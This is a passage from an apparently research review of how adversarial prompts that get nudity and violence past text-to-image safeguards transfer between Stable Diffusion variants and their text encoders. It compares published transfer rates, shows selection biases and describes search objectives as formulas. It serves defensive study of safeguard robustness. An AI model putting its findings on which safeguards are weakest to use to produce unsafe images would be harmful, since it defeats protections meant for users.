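Repeated prompts complicate the comparison between rows. In the main experiments, the share of distinct prompts from the scoring version was 31 per cent on SLD-medium, 38 on SLD-strong, 57 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 72 on SLD-weak and 89 on SLD-max. Prompts from the most repetitive sources also transfer best. On three of the five targets, the order of the sources by transfer rate is exactly the reverse of their order by distinctness, and on the other two only SLD-medium and SLD-strong change places. The prompts a search repeats are usually reliable, and every copy that transfers is counted again. The match is only suggestive because the shares of distinct prompts are averages over three sets of starting examples, while the transfer test used one. Still, counting each distinct prompt once could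 well change the order of the rows.

Mehrabi and colleagues do not compare searching SLD-max directly with transferring prompts to it, but their figures allow the comparison. If the transfer test used the same runs as the direct success rates above, the search on plain Stable Diffusion produced about 932 successful prompts, of which about 510 also worked on SLD-max. The search on SLD-max itself produced about 362. Searching plain Stable Diffusion would therefore have found more prompts that work on SLD-max, but the prompts found on SLD-max were much more varied, so this advantage could disappear once duplicates are removed. P4D's success against SLD-max also rose when its developers switched off the guidance during the search.

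### Different kinds of safeguard

The P4D experiments used safeguards that differ in kind as well as strength. Chin and colleagues took nudity prompts found on each of four safeguarded models (ESD, two settings of SLD, and a model with a negative prompt) and tested them on the other three. They also ran all the prompts on unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. A prompt succeeded if any of three images was unsafe. The first figure in each cell is for P4D-N, which generates the whole token string, and the second is for P4D-K, which keeps the words of the original prompt.

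| Found on | ESD | SLD-max | SLD-strong | Negative prompt | Unmodified SD 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | – | 94.9 / 91.1 | 96.9 / 93.9 | 62.2 / 55.3 | 81.1 / 84.9 |
| SLD-max | 17.8 / 32.6 | – | 83.3 / 81.4 | 31.1 / 30.2 | 55.6 / 50.0 |
| SLD-strong | 19.3 / 25.0 | 71.9 / 45.8 | – | 17.5 / 20.8 | 47.4 / 50.0 |
| Negative prompt | 41.3 / 36.6 | 71.4 / 62.0 | 71.4 / 83.1 | – | 90.5 / 84.5 |

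The P4D-N percentages are based on 196 prompts from ESD, 90 from SLD-max, 57 from SLD-strong and 63 from the negative-prompt model, so small differences between the lower rows mean little.

Prompts found on ESD transferred best, working on both SLD models more than 90 per cent of the time. Only 18 to 33 per cent of the prompts found on SLD worked on ESD, and they worked about as rarely on the negative-prompt model. Chin and colleagues point out that these two hardest targets use quite different safeguards, since ESD has a retrained denoiser and the negative-prompt model relies on guidance.

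P4D's search method may explain part of the imbalance between ESD and SLD. When searching on SLD, P4D switched off the guidance and took gradients from the original denoiser, so it did not optimize the prompts for ESD's retrained one. The search on ESD had to find prompts that work in the retrained denoiser, and more than four in five of these also worked in the original.

The last column is harder to explain, because SLD uses exactly the same weights as Stable Diffusion 1.4. Only about half of the prompts found on SLD produced an unsafe image once the guidance was removed, compared with 87 to 99 per cent in the FLIRT table. Lucky seeds can't explain the drop, because P4D's prompts succeeded on SLD with nearly every new seed. Classifier errors probably can't either, since Chin and colleagues had people check the flagged images. Many of these strings apparently work only while the guidance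 is on. SLD pushes the picture away from a fixed list of concepts, and when a string has no readable meaning, this may produce images its developers did not intend. Random strings also produced flagged images far more often on SLD than on ESD, which fits this explanation, but testing it would require running the same strings on the unmodified model.

Prompts from the negative-prompt model transferred much better to Stable Diffusion 1.4, at rates of 90.5 and 84.5 per cent, although the negative-prompt model is built on version 2.0 and has different weights. In this experiment, identical weights were therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high transfer rate.

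### How much depends on the target

Two later studies also test Receler and AdvUnlearn, whose developers trained them against adversarial prompts. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Models via In-Context Experience Replay* (Chin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes ICER, a search in which a language model rewrites prompts and learns from its earlier successes. Zhi-Yi Chin is also the first author of the P4D paper. In *AutoPrompt*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write additions to harmless prompts. Both searches need only the generator's images and produce plain-language prompts. In both studies, all four safety-modified models derive from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

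AutoPrompt and ICER count successes differently. AutoPrompt follows P4D's rule of three images per prompt. The ICER tables give the share of unique cases from one model that also succeed on another "in our n-shot attack setting". In that setting, the language model writes five candidates for each starting prompt and each candidate gets three images, so a case may have had up to 15 chances. ICER also requires the unsafe image to resemble the one the original prompt produced, which makes success harder. The cells below give ICER's rate for nudity, ICER's rate for violence and AutoPrompt's single rate, in that order.

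| Found on | ESD | SLD-max | Receler | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | – | 53.7 / 41.0 / 59.3 | 32.3 / 48.4 / 41.5 | 17.3 / 23.0 / 9.8 |
| SLD-max | 45.8 / 58.9 / 44.0 | – | 30.6 / 51.9 / 39.7 | 21.8 / 22.5 / 11.3 |
| Receler | 39.7 / 62.8 / 45.2 | 49.6 / 45.0 / 72.6 | – | 13.5 / 23.3 / 11.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 34.1 / 40.2 / 63.9 | 45.5 / 34.1 / 77.0 | 25.0 / 35.4 / 70.5 | – |

Liu and colleagues' table is labelled "P4D-N", but this is almost certainly a leftover label on results for AutoPrompt's prompts. The percentages correspond to 123, 141, 73 and 61 prompts for the four sources, which are exactly the numbers of nudity prompts with which AutoPrompt succeeded on them.

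In ICER's nudity results, transfer depends more on the target model than on the source model. SLD-max lets through 45 to 54 per cent of the prompts, whichever model they were found on, and AdvUnlearn lets through 13 to 22 per cent. For violence the easiest target is ESD, at 40 to 63 per cent, so a safeguard's rank depends on the kind of content. But AdvUnlearn is the hardest target throughout, and in the AutoPrompt test about one in ten prompts found on each of the other three models also worked on it.

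ICER's transfer rates are also close to its success rates in direct search. Direct searches for nudity succeeded with 57 per cent of the starting prompts on SLD-max, 49 per cent on ESD, 36 per cent on Receler and 18 per cent on AdvUnlearn. Cases that had already succeeded on another model succeeded about as often or slightly less often. The comparison is rough because a direct search can adapt to its target, but it gives no evidence that success on one of these models makes success on another much more likely than expected from the target's own weakness.

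Tests with ready-made collections of adversarial prompts produce a similar ranking. *Uni-AdaVD* (2026), which proposes its own safeguard, reports results for two such collections on many modified versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They succeeded 57 to 64 per cent of the time on SLD, 41 to 55 per cent on ESD, and at most about 2 per cent on AdvUnlearn. These rates cover whole collections, so they are not strictly transfer rates. In the same comparison, two gradient searches with access to the model's internals each succeeded about 20 per cent of the time on AdvUnlearn, so testing with only the ready-made prompts would have made it seem almost immune.

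*M-ErasureBench* (2025) measures how often a concept that developers tried to erase comes back, whether or not the concept is harmful. Switching from ordinary to adversarial prompts raised this rate from 26.5 to 66.7 per cent on ESD but left it at about 15 per cent on Receler. That result suggests that Receler's training against adversarial prompts succeeded, but between 25 and 71 per cent of the prompts that ICER and AutoPrompt found on other models also worked on Receler. Selection probably explains part of the difference, since those prompts had all already beaten at least one safeguard.

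### Universal prompts

Prompts that work on every model in a test are called universal in these papers. For P4D, Chin and colleagues pooled the successful prompts from all four safety-modified models, removed duplicates, and ran the pool on each model. Universal prompts made up 37.3 per cent of the 405 P4D-N prompts and 31.9 per cent of the 384 P4D-K prompts.

These shares depend heavily on how many prompts came from each source. Nearly half of the P4D-N prompts came from ESD, whose prompts transferred best. A prompt from another source can be universal only if it also works on ESD and the negative-prompt model. According to the transfer table, at most 16 prompts from SLD-max, 10 from SLD-strong and 26 from the negative-prompt model did so. About 151 prompts were universal, so at least 99 of them came from ESD. If each source had contributed the same number of prompts, the universal share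 would have been lower.

Pooling also inflates the success rates for single models, because every prompt counts as a success on the model where the search found it. The P4D-N pool had a success rate of 61 per cent on ESD, which falls to about 25 per cent when the prompts found on ESD are left out.

The shares of universal prompts are smaller in the ICER tests, and Chin and colleagues list them by source. The counts here are reconstructed from the published percentages.

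| Found on | Nudity: universal cases | Share | Violence: universal cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 24 of 300 | 8.0% | 10 of 161 | 6.2% |
| SLD-max | 27 of 330 | 8.2% | 15 of 129 | 11.6% |
| Receler | 28 of 252 | 11.1% | 6 of 129 | 4.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 19 of 132 | 14.4% | 16 of 82 | 19.5% |

AdvUnlearn has the highest share of universal cases for both nudity and violence, which Chin and colleagues take as a sign that overcoming a stronger safeguard produces more robust attacks. For nudity, however, AdvUnlearn contributed the fewest universal cases of any source, and its share is highest only because its total is so small. For violence, it contributed 16, one more than SLD-max.

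The arithmetic behind this is general. Suppose that researchers run one pool of candidates on every model. A universal prompt succeeds on every model by definition, so the universal share among the prompts that succeed on model $A$ is

$$P(\text{all} \mid A) = \frac{P(\text{all})}{P(A)}$$

The numerator is the same whichever model is the source, so the share is highest for the model on which the fewest prompts succeed. Prompts found on AdvUnlearn have already succeeded on the hardest of the four models to attack, while prompts from the other three sources still have to. The formula applies only approximately because the ICER searches did not share one pool of finished prompts, but under it AdvUnlearn would lead even if the prompts from all four sources were equally good.

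The same reasoning explains much of the asymmetry between pairs of models in ICER's results. Of the 300 nudity cases found on ESD, 97 also worked on Receler; of the 252 found on Receler, 100 also worked on ESD. These counts are almost equal, so the transfer rates of 32 and 40 per cent differ mainly because the totals do. The largest mismatch is between SLD-max and Receler, with 101 cases transferring in one direction and 125 in the other. P4D's counts differ much more by direction, with about 186 of its P4D-N prompts transferring from ESD to SLD-max and only 16 the other way.

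### Testing whether prompts from better-defended models transfer further

A search that has to beat a strong safeguard might plausibly be forced to find prompts that work almost anywhere, and AutoPrompt's results seem to confirm this. Liu and colleagues remark that prompts found on AdvUnlearn had success rates above 40 per cent on all three other models, but the rates in their table are much higher, at 64, 77 and 70 per cent. With only 61 prompts, the first rate could be anywhere from about 51 to 75 per cent. Prompts found on Receler worked on SLD-max nearly as often, at 73 per cent. The advantage of AdvUnlearn's prompts is clearest with Receler as the target, where prompts found on ESD and SLD-max succeeded only about 40 per cent of the time.

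ICER found the opposite. Prompts from AdvUnlearn had the lowest transfer rate to each individual target, for both nudity and violence. They ranked highest only in the universal share, which is calculated in a way that favours them.

FLIRT's table only partly supports the idea that prompts found against better-defended models transfer better. Transfer generally improved as the source's guidance got stronger, from SLD-weak through SLD-medium to SLD-strong. But prompts from plain Stable Diffusion transferred better than those from SLD-weak to all three stronger settings, and prompts from SLD-max, the best-defended source, transferred worst to every target.

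In P4D's tests, whether the best-defended model was also the best source of transferable prompts depends on how defence is measured. ESD blocked more of the ordinary nudity prompts than the two SLD models did, and by that measure the best-defended of the three was also the best source. But P4D's two variants together got past ESD's safeguards with 67 per cent of the starting prompts, a higher rate than on any other model, so ESD was the weakest against direct search. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) reports similar reversals in tests of prompts from another gradient search on safety-modified versions of SDXL-Turbo, a faster relative of Stable Diffusion XL. One safeguard that was weak against ordinary prompts did well against the adversarial ones, and a second did the reverse. The paper attributes the inconsistency to the limited transferability of such prompts between models, though it could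 also mean that the two safeguards have different weak points.

A difference in the starting prompts offers a simpler explanation for the conflict between the studies. P4D starts from prompts that are unsafe on the unmodified generator but safe on the modified one. Chin and colleagues had 361 of these for ESD, 204 for SLD-max and 112 for SLD-strong. All three models derive from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so at least 157 of ESD's 361 starting prompts had already produced an unsafe image on SLD-max before the search changed them. For SLD-strong the number is at least 249, or 69 per cent. Since P4D aims to recreate the picture from the starting prompt, it is not very surprising that over 90 per cent of ESD's prompts then counted as transferring to SLD.

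Liu and colleagues also chose AutoPrompt's starting prompts separately for each model, from those it blocked, so a model that blocks more will contribute more prompts that the other models never blocked. ICER avoids this problem because Chin and colleagues kept only starting prompts that had failed on all the safety-modified models in the study. With that control, the transfer rate from ESD to SLD-max was 54 per cent, compared with 91 to 95 per cent in P4D, and the advantage of AdvUnlearn's prompts on single targets disappeared. The studies also differ in their searches and counting rules, so this doesn't prove that the choice of starting prompts explains the different results. But prompts from one strongly defended source transferred best in both studies with separate starting sets, and not in the study with a common set.

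Testing the same candidate prompts on each source model doesn't entirely remove selection effects. Suppose that half of 1,000 candidates are strong and half are weak. The strong ones succeed 90 per cent of the time on an easy source model, 50 per cent on a hard source model and 80 per cent on the target model. The weak ones succeed 50, 5 and 20 per cent of the time, respectively. The easy source passes on 700 prompts, of which 410 work on the target, a transfer rate of 59 per cent. The hard source passes on 275, of which 205 work, a rate of 75 per cent. The hard source's rate is higher only because a smaller share of the prompts it passes on are weak, and the easy source still yields twice as many prompts that work on the target.

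This kind of selection should also have helped AdvUnlearn's prompts in the ICER tests, yet they transferred worse than the others to every target. One possible reason is that AdvUnlearn modifies the text encoder, while ESD, SLD and Receler all keep the original. A prompt that suits the modified encoder may lose some of its effect on the other three models.

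## Whether a shared text encoder explains transfer

AdvUnlearn's modified text encoder may help explain why its prompts transferred poorly in the ICER tests. A shared encoder is also a plausible explanation for transfer more generally, because four of the five open generators compared earlier contain CLIP ViT-L/14.

### The argument and its predictions

The argument from a shared encoder runs as follows:

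- A found prompt works because of the vectors that the text encoder produces from it.
- Many generators contain the same text encoder, so they get the same vectors from the same prompt.
- Different denoisers draw much the same thing from the same vectors.
- A prompt found on one of these generators will therefore usually work on the others.

A generator with encoder $f$ and denoiser $D$ turns a prompt $x$ and starting noise $z$ into the picture $D(f(x), z)$. A second generator with the same encoder but its own denoiser $D'$ produces $D'(f(x), z)$. The two pictures can differ even though the vectors $f(x)$ are identical. Both denoisers were trained on the vectors of real captions, so they probably produce similar pictures from vectors of that kind. But a token string can produce vectors unlike those of any caption, and neither denoiser was trained on such vectors.

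Every prompt works through the encoder, even a request for a picture of a cat, because the denoiser never receives the words. Saying that found prompts work through the encoder therefore doesn't distinguish them from other prompts. A shared encoder is a shared defect only if it makes a mistake, such as giving a meaningless string the vectors of a violent scene. When it gives those vectors to a plain description of a violent scene, it is working properly, and any other good encoder would do the equivalent.

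If encoder mistakes are behind most transfer, three things should follow:

- Prompts should transfer often between generators that have the same encoder and separately trained denoisers.
- Prompts should seldom transfer when the encoder changes, even if the generators learned from similar images.
- Replacing the encoder inside one generator should stop most of the old prompts from working.

The usual open models make it hard to isolate the effect of a shared encoder on transfer. No two of the five generators in the table at the start have exactly the same set of encoders. Most of the safety-modified versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 share an encoder, but their denoisers were all adapted from the same original. Most of the useful evidence therefore comes from cases where the encoder changes.

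### Searching with the encoder alone

If prompts work by exploiting the encoder, a search should be able to find them without ever running the denoiser. Zhuang, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *A Pilot Study of Query-Free Adversarial Attack against Stable Diffusion*, tested this on harmless prompts. Their search had access only to CLIP ViT-L/14. It added five characters to a prompt $x$ and looked for the altered prompt $x'$ that minimised

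$$\cos\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

which is the similarity between the encoder's outputs for the two versions. Only afterwards did the researchers give the altered prompts to Stable Diffusion 1.4.

They generated ten images from each of 20 prompts and measured the effect with the CLIP score, which is the similarity CLIP computes between an image and a text, in this case the original prompt. Unaltered prompts had an average score of 0.277. Adding five random characters hardly changed it (0.271), while the most effective of three search procedures lowered it to 0.203, a drop of more than three times the standard deviation among the unaltered prompts. A second version of the search was designed to remove one chosen object from the image and leave the rest alone. The score for that object fell from 0.229 to 0.186, compared with 0.223 for random characters.

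One case suggests that the added characters did not work by spelling something. An altered prompt for a bicycle against a wall produced pictures that seemed related to a film about a robot. Zhuang and colleagues suspected that an added letter had combined with a neighbouring word to form the film's title, and tested the idea with three additions they wrote themselves. Those prompts scored between 0.285 and 0.297, close to the original prompt's 0.293, while the prompt found by the search scored 0.217.

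The experiment shows that a change in the encoder's output is enough to change the picture. It doesn't show that the encoder alone is enough to find unsafe prompts. Moving the output away from a caption is much easier than moving it towards a particular picture, because almost any direction leads away from the caption but few lead towards the picture. The researchers tested only one generator, so they report no transfer rate.

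Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Universal Semantic Triggers for Text-to-Image Synthesis*, did aim at particular pictures, including nudity and violence. A universal semantic trigger is a short token string that brings the same content into the picture when somebody adds it to any of many different prompts. This search, too, used only CLIP's text encoder. For each caption $x_i$ in a set of 1,000 captions about people, the researchers wrote a version $\hat{x}_i$ that stated the intended content openly. The search then looked for a single trigger $t$ that minimised

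$$\sum_i \Big[1 - \cos\big(f(x_i + t),\, f(\hat{x}_i)\big)\Big]$$

so that the encoder would treat a caption with the trigger much like the open version. The researchers barred words with an obvious link to the content, which makes it less likely that a trigger works through its plain meaning.

They tried the triggers on 1,000 captions from a different collection, using Stable Diffusion 1.4. On their scale, 0 means the pictures contain no more of the content than those from the original captions, and 1 means as much as those from the open versions. Four-token triggers reached 0.73 for nudity and 0.67 for violence, while random strings stayed at or below 0.05. The scale relies on CLIP, which also guided the search, so human ratings are an important check. Evaluators compared 100 pictures made with each trigger against pictures from the original captions and picked the one with more of the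 content, with half a point for a tie. A score of 50 means no difference. The four-token nudity trigger scored 90 and the open versions 91.5. For violence, the scores were 68.5 and 75.5.

This is good evidence that, on one generator, strings chosen only for their effect on the encoder can produce unsafe pictures. Zhai and colleagues then ran a new search for each of three other models, instead of testing the same triggers on other generators that contain CLIP. They present example pictures for all three models, which were Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 2.1, and an early latent diffusion model with an encoder based on BERT, a language model from Google. Because a new search can adapt to its encoder, these examples suggest that triggers exist for every encoder they tried, including one unrelated to CLIP, but do not show that any single trigger works on two generators.

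Zhai and colleagues also mistakenly write that Stable Diffusion XL and 2.1 have the same text encoder as version 1.4, which their own table of encoders contradicts. Even a proper transfer test from 1.4 to 2.1 would have been between different encoders. The study's one real transfer test, on three versions of Midjourney, had mixed results, which the paper illustrates with examples but does not quantify. Outsiders can't inspect Midjourney's encoder, so those examples are weak evidence on whether a shared encoder is responsible.

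### Token strings that failed on a generator with a different encoder

Shahgir, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks*, tested token strings on generators other than the one where they had found them. Their task was a harmless one: they searched for five tokens that, when added to a prompt for one object, would make the generator draw another, such as a cabin instead of a backpack in a forest. The search objective used only the text encoder, rewarding similarity to the prompt for the new object and penalising similarity to the prompt for the old one.

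For each of 100 such swaps, the researchers ran the search ten times and generated five images per string. A string counted as a success if most of its five images matched the new description and not the old one. The researchers checked this with InstructBLIP, a model that answers questions about images. On a sample of 200, its answers matched the majority of three human raters 86 per cent of the time. The search succeeded in 26.4 per cent of attempts on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 21.8 per cent on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

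The strings from 2.1 did not work on 1.4, or vice versa, and neither set worked on DALL·E 3. Shahgir and colleagues report these outcomes in a few sentences of an appendix, without saying how many strings they tried. If they tried all of the roughly 264 successful strings from 2.1 and none worked, the true transfer rate is probably below about 1 per cent. If they tried 20, it could be as high as 14 per cent. Both bounds assume that the strings are independent, which is doubtful when ten of them come from the same swap.

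Luck in the original selection can't easily explain the failure, because requiring most of five images to be unsafe removes far more weak prompts than requiring one. For the hypothetical 1,000 candidates used earlier, the majority rule gives a repeat rate of 94 per cent, against 77 per cent when a prompt needs only one unsafe image. A fall from about that level to around zero is a real loss of effect.

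The result fits the prediction that prompts should seldom transfer when the encoder changes, even between generators both trained on LAION images. The harmless task is an advantage in one respect, because filtering explicit images out of version 2's training data could by itself stop a nudity prompt from transferring, but the developers had no reason to filter out backpacks or cabins.

The task's success criterion makes transfer look rarer than it would be for unsafe content. A picture with both the old and the new object counted as a failure, so a string had to add the new object and remove the old one. Shahgir and colleagues observed that their searches tended to put the new object's name into the string, and that when the name was forbidden, the search found a close equivalent. Such a word should have some effect with any encoder, so on the second generator the strings may well have added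 the new object without removing the old one. A judge of unsafe images would have counted the equivalent result as a success, because a picture containing nudity is unsafe whatever else it shows.

Removing an object may depend more on the specific encoder than adding a new one does. When the researchers restricted the search to single keyboard characters, it could remove an object from the picture but not replace it with a chosen one. They suspect that such characters disturb CLIP's output without adding information to it, which matches the results of Zhuang and colleagues. Such a disturbance has no meaning that another encoder could represent.

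### The inference that training data is the main cause

Shahgir and colleagues also conclude from the failed transfer that training data probably plays the main role in whether such a string succeeds, because the two encoders have the same architecture and number of parameters. The reasoning is that if two networks differ only in their training data, a difference in behaviour must come from the data.

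But the two encoders also differ in size, as the L and H in their names indicate. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), who worked with both networks in *Robustness in Both Domains*, treat ViT-H/14 as the larger and mention its larger embedding dimension, meaning that it describes a text with more numbers. In *PromptSafe*, Jing, Yang and colleagues (2025) likewise had to deal with mismatched dimensions when they moved learned vectors between the encoders of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2. Size could therefore explain the failed transfer as well as training data could.

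The inference would still be weak if the sizes were corrected. Training starts from random weights, so two networks of the same design can end up with different quirks even after learning from the same data. The generators also have different denoisers, and the experiment did not vary the encoder and the denoiser separately. Testing DALL·E 3 does not help isolate the encoder's effect, because every component of that model may be different.

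"Training data" is also ambiguous, because a generator like Stable Diffusion depends on two sets of captioned images, one used to train the encoder and one used to train the denoiser. If the encoder's data shaped the mistakes that a search exploits, those mistakes are still in the encoder, and every generator that uses it will have them. So the conclusion of Shahgir and colleagues, even if correct, would be a more detailed version of the encoder explanation. Data shared by the denoisers would be a rival explanation, but here both denoisers learned from LAION images and the strings still failed.

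A fresh search worked about as often on 1.4 as on 2.1. This counts against another suggestion by Shahgir and colleagues, that text-to-image models may be harder to attack than language models because the strings do not transfer. Two conditions predicted success on both models. The first was how reliably the generator drew the new object when asked for it directly. The second was whether the encoder placed a prompt with the noun left blank closer to the old object or to the new one. The search succeeded 60 per cent of the time on 2.1 and 55 per cent on 1.4 when both conditions were favourable, and about 5 and 6 per cent when both were unfavourable. The researchers sorted the swaps separately for each model, so the favourable groups did not contain the same swaps. Still, the two generators appear to have the same kind of weakness, and testing only the transferred strings would have missed it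 in both.

### Token strings that worked despite a different encoder

The P4D experiments are evidence against this explanation. The negative-prompt model was the only one with the OpenCLIP encoder, yet 90 per cent of its P4D-N strings worked on unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.4. The sample was small, so the true rate is probably between 81 and 96 per cent. Strings from the SLD models, which share an encoder with Stable Diffusion 1.4, did much worse on both that model and ESD.

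If the encoder determined which strings transfer, the SLD strings should have done better. SLD's guidance may explain their poor results, but the 90 per cent rate doesn't depend on any comparison with SLD, and it is very hard to reconcile with the idea that a token string depends on its encoder.

Several differences in design could explain why P4D's strings transferred between encoders when those of Shahgir and colleagues did not. A P4D prompt succeeded if one image out of three was unsafe, and nothing had to disappear from the picture. The unmodified generator had no safeguard, so a string that only hinted at nudity might have been enough. Random strings would probably do worse, because their success rates on the protected models were much lower, but Chin and colleagues did not report their rate on the unprotected one.

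The searches also had different objectives. P4D matched the denoiser's predictions, so its strings had to work through the whole generator. They may contain more fragments with an ordinary meaning, as the object-swapping strings did when they included the name of the new object. A researcher could test this by deleting the tokens recognisably related to nudity from each string, checking that the rest still works on the source model, and then measuring transfer again. If the transfer rate fell sharply, the ordinary meaning of those tokens would explain most of the transfer.

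### Why readable prompts depend less on the encoder

Encoders such as CLIP and OpenCLIP learned from huge numbers of real captions, including many descriptions of burning houses. Both learned to give these descriptions vectors that match pictures of burning houses. The two encoders' vectors are quite different, but each denoiser learned to work with those of its own encoder. A new sentence about a burning house will therefore produce roughly the right picture on either generator.

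Training does not force the encoders to agree on strings of unrelated word fragments, because almost no captions look like that. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a search over five-token strings has roughly $3 \times 10^{23}$ to choose from. Shahgir and colleagues ran searches that each considered 512 candidates at each of 100 steps, using gradients to guide which tokens to try.

A simple model shows what such selection does. Suppose that a prompt's score on encoder $A$, meaning how strongly it evokes the intended content, is the sum of a part $m$ that any good encoder would find in the words and an error $e_A$ peculiar to that encoder. On encoder $B$ the score is $m$ plus a different error:

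$$s_A = m + e_A \qquad s_B = m + e_B$$

If the three quantities are independent and normally distributed, the two errors vary equally, and scores are measured from their average, then the expected score on $B$ of a prompt selected on $A$ is

$$E[s_B \mid s_A] = \rho\, s_A \qquad \rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(m)}{\operatorname{Var}(m) + \operatorname{Var}(e)}$$

Among readable sentences, scores vary mostly with meaning, so $\rho$ is high. At $\rho = 0.9$, a sentence that scores four standard deviations above average on $A$ will score about 3.6 above average on $B$. Among random token strings, meaning varies little and errors vary a lot, so $\rho$ is low. At $\rho = 0.1$, a string that scores equally well on $A$ will score only about 0.4 standard deviations above average on $B$, because the search mostly found an error in $A$ rather than something both encoders respond to.

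The values of $\rho$ here are invented, and real searches do not sample at random. But the model explains how both sets of experiments with token strings can be right. A string with a few meaningful words has a higher $\rho$ than one made only of fragments, so it will transfer better, even if both are unreadable to a person. Transfer therefore depends on how much of a prompt's effect comes from its meaning, and readability is only a rough guide to that.

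*Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) claims "strong cross-model transferability" for readable prompts in a study of Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and DALL·E 3. Even a high, precisely measured transfer rate from Stable Diffusion 1.4 to Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX would not by itself rule out a shared encoder as the explanation, because all three models contain CLIP ViT-L. That encoder has only a small role in FLUX, so transfer to FLUX would be stronger evidence against this explanation than transfer to Stable Diffusion 3. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1 would be a cleaner pair to test with readable prompts, as they are with token strings.

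Transfer of readable prompts between different encoders would not be surprising. The *InGuard* test used prompts that nobody had optimised against a particular encoder, and those in the gore category still worked most of the time on all five models.

### Changing the encoder and keeping the rest

Comparing two generators always changes more than one thing. Replacing the encoder inside a single generator avoids the problem, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues did this with encoders that they had retrained to resist small misspellings. Their method, LEAF, starts from CLIP's text encoder and adjusts its weights $\theta$ to solve

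$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{x_i'} \big\lVert f_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i) - f_\theta(x_i') \big\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is a caption and $x_i'$ a version with at most one character changed. The inner maximum stands for the most damaging misspelling, which the training approximates with a fast search. The new encoder thus learns to give a misspelt caption nearly the same vectors that the original CLIP gave the correct one. Because the vectors stay close to the original ones, the new encoder can go into an existing generator without any retraining of the denoiser.

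The researchers then looked for two-character changes to a caption that moved the encoder's output as far as possible from its output for the original caption. They ran this search separately for the original and the retrained encoders and generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL. The table gives the results for captions from MS-COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The CLIP scores are on a scale 100 times larger than that of Zhuang and colleagues. Flagged images triggered Stable Diffusion's own filter. The researchers counted them only for version 1.5.

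| Generator | Encoder | Score, original captions | Score, two characters changed | Flagged, original captions | Flagged, two characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | original | 31.50 | 22.96 | 0.64% | 2.16% |
| SD 1.5 | retrained | 31.00 | 25.23 | 0.46% | 0.62% |
| SDXL | both original | 31.90 | 24.65 | – | – |
| SDXL | both retrained | 31.80 | 27.14 | – | – |

With the original encoder, changing two characters more than tripled the share of flagged images, although the search had no unsafe goal and the captions described ordinary scenes. With the retrained encoder, the share stayed at the level the original encoder produced from correct captions. The denoiser was the same throughout, so the encoder must have caused the difference. This is the best evidence available here that encoder mistakes can lead to images that a safety filter flags.

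But the effect is small in absolute terms, and some flags may be false alarms caused by strange-looking pictures. The effect also shrinks as more characters are changed. At four characters, the shares were 2.70 per cent with the original encoder and 1.44 per cent with the retrained one. SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP retrained specifically to avoid unsafe content, had higher shares than LEAF at two and four characters but a slightly lower one at three.

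The search started afresh for each encoder, so these figures don't measure transfer. To measure it, the researchers would have had to test the retrained encoder on captions altered against the original one. Those captions would probably have changed the pictures less than the freshly altered ones did, because they weren't adapted to the retrained encoder. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also studied only small edits to captions, not changes to whole tokens, so their results don't show how a retrained encoder would respond to strings like P4D's.

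In Stable Diffusion XL, which has two text encoders, the search had to find changes that moved the output of both at once. After two changed characters, the average similarity to the original output was still 0.48, compared with 0.33 for the single encoder of version 1.5. One possible reason is that a change that shifts one encoder's output often shifts the other's less, as would be expected if their errors were independent. Another is that the second encoder, which is much larger, is less sensitive to such changes.

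AdvUnlearn also changes the text encoder but not the denoiser, and it was tested with readable prompts and unsafe content. In the ICER tests, prompts found on AdvUnlearn succeeded less often on each of the other three models than the average for prompts from the remaining two, by 6 to 9 percentage points for nudity and 9 to 21 for violence. The different encoder may therefore have reduced transfer, but between a quarter and a half of the prompts still worked. In the AutoPrompt tests, which used separate starting prompts for each model, AdvUnlearn's prompts succeeded more often than the others, by 11 to 30 points. Changing the encoder evidently does not have a large and consistent effect on the transfer of readable prompts, at least when the new encoder is a retrained version of the old one.

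### Safety vectors moved between encoders

Jing and colleagues' PromptSafe is a defence, but it raises the same question about transfer. It adds learned vectors to the text vectors that go into the denoiser. Jing and colleagues trained the learned vectors on 572 pairs of unsafe prompts and safe rewritings, so that the denoiser's prediction for the unsafe prompt would resemble its prediction for the safe one. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method lowered the average share of unsafe images over four categories from 38.19 to 2.36 per cent.

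A learned vector doesn't correspond to any word and has no plain meaning that would hold across encoders, so it should be especially likely to depend on a particular one. Vectors trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4 remained effective on version 1.5, which has the same encoder. They were less effective on Stable Diffusion 2 and XL. Jing and colleagues call this drop moderate and attribute it to incompatible encoders. Vectors trained directly on Stable Diffusion 2 and 2.1 reduced the unsafe shares to very low levels, so the method works on newer models and the loss came from moving the vectors.

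On Stable Diffusion XL, the borrowed vectors still reduced the share of unsafe sexual images by more than 18 per cent, but this effect is harder to interpret. The vectors may have kept some of their function, or they may have disrupted generation enough to spoil unsafe images along with others. Random vectors of the same size would be a useful control, since any reduction they caused could not come from anything learned in training.

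The successful transfer to version 1.5 is also ambiguous. Versions 1.4 and 1.5 belong to the same series, and their denoisers are probably very similar too. Jing and colleagues trained the vectors through the denoiser, so the vectors could have fitted the denoiser of 1.4 as closely as its encoder. Their continued effect on 1.5 could therefore be explained equally well by a shared encoder or a nearly identical denoiser.

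## Transfer from open models to commercial generators

Researchers can inspect a downloaded model, swap its encoder or switch off its filter, but a commercial service returns only an image or a refusal. What they can learn about the service from a transfer rate therefore depends on how much outsiders know about its generator.

### Kinds of commercial target

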